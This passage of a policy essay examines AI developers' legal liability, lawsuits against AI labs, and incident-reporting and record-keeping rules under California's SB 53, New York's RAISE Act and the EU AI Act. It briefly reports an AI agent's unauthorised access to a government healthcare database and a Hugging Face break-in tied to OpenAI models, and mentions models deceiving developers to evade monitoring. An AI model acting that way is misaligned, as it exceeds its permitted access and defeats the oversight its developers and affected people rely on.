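Most of these methods produce documents that a lawyer can later use to argue that the company knew of a risk. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law and allege that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems.

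Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens by drawing heavily on the companies' own leaders. The plaintiffs quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and cite Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. They also cite a Google DeepMind paper on the dangers of AI, and a filing from the same week in which Anthropic told investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs conclude that the companies know "there is no reliable method to control their AI systems".

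The quotations are weak evidence for that conclusion. Altman was speaking seven years before ChatGPT. Amodei's 25% is about the future of AI as a whole, not any one of Anthropic's models, and a company selling shares has a legal reason to list every serious risk it can identify. This year's incidents, such as an AI agent's unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database, are stronger evidence for the plaintiffs because they bear directly on whether developers can keep current systems within limits. The material as a whole supports the claim that the companies' leaders had recorded the hazard and took it seriously in general terms, but it doesn't establish that they expected a catastrophe from a particular model.

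Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs are asking a court to act before a catastrophe, so hindsight cannot sway the judge. But the lack of a catastrophe also makes the danger difficult to prove. Lawyers were already urging caution about such suits in September, according to Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*.

Companies have some reason to fear candour. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, write that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting and sharing incidents. Promising to be careful can also lead to a lawsuit. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in Florida and California accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow down together. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI,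 SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the users' claim that this could harm paying subscribers. The same four companies faced another suit, within two months of this one, for not stopping.

Rewarding companies for not looking for faults would be worse. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and victims would win 20% of the time against a company that never looked for it, but 60% of the time against one that found it and wrote it down. A company that doesn't look can expect to pay $10 million in damages (5% × 20% × $1 billion). If it looks, and a repair cuts the risk to 1%, it can expect to pay $6 million in damages plus the cost of the search and repair. Looking would therefore save the company money only if the search and repair cost less than $4 million, although they would prevent $40 million of harm on average. If victims could also win 60%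 of the time against a company that should have looked and didn't, looking would save the company money as long as the search and repair cost less than $24 million.

This is a reason for courts to ask what a competent developer would have found, and to apply that standard whether or not a company published warnings. Delaware's Court of Chancery took a similar approach when it let shareholders pursue a claim that Boeing's directors had no proper system for hearing about safety problems. A published warning would then count in a company's favor as evidence that it had looked for risks. The company could still be criticized for its response, and publishing an alarming forecast should not protect a developer that then changes nothing.

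Aviation offers a partial model. Winfield and colleagues explain that information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish individuals or pursue legal claims. This gives witnesses less reason to withhold information, but it also disadvantages victims, who may need the same information in court. A similar rule for AI could protect what people tell safety investigators while leaving a company's ordinary emails and decisions available as evidence.

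### What the law preserves

California has required some of these records since January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must describe how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what would lead them to update it. They must review it at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version with a justification. If they black out part of a published document, they must keep the full text for five years.

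These rules will supply much of the data for the test Barkett and colleagues propose. But the justifications need careful reading, because a company that loosened a rule to keep up with a rival is unlikely to say so.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public cannot obtain the reports through a records request, so developers risk less by being candid. Officials may still share the reports with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

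New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it uses California's definition of a critical safety incident. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have 72 hours to report such an incident and must also publish safety frameworks.

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
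| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |

None of these laws is designed to capture early warnings. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers harm that has already happened. California's mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe. It makes one exception, for a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to bring it out. What OpenAI's staff saw in May and June 2026 probably would not have qualified. The Hugging Face break-in may not have qualified either, since nobody was hurt.

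Hindsight could also affect how officials apply the California law. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Whoever has to decide whether a disaster was foreseeable will already know that it happened. The law also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that published a well-reasoned estimate of 2% would not break that rule merely because harm followed.

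Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep other records besides an incident report, such as complete, timestamped logs of what each AI agent received and produced, including its written reasoning, a changelog for each model version, and details of the tools the agent used. The written reasoning needs some caution because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

Storage costs and privacy limit how long companies keep such logs. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. If OpenAI had kept its internal logs for only 30 days, those from late May would have been gone before anyone linked its models to Hugging Face on 20 July. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an incident is more likely or could be more severe, even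 if nothing has gone wrong yet.

Such logs show what a model did, but judging the developer requires knowing what its staff understood. For that, Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of design changes, safeguards, the risks a company assumed, and who could approve a decision or escalate a concern. At OpenAI, the most valuable such record would be the approval for the 7 July restart.
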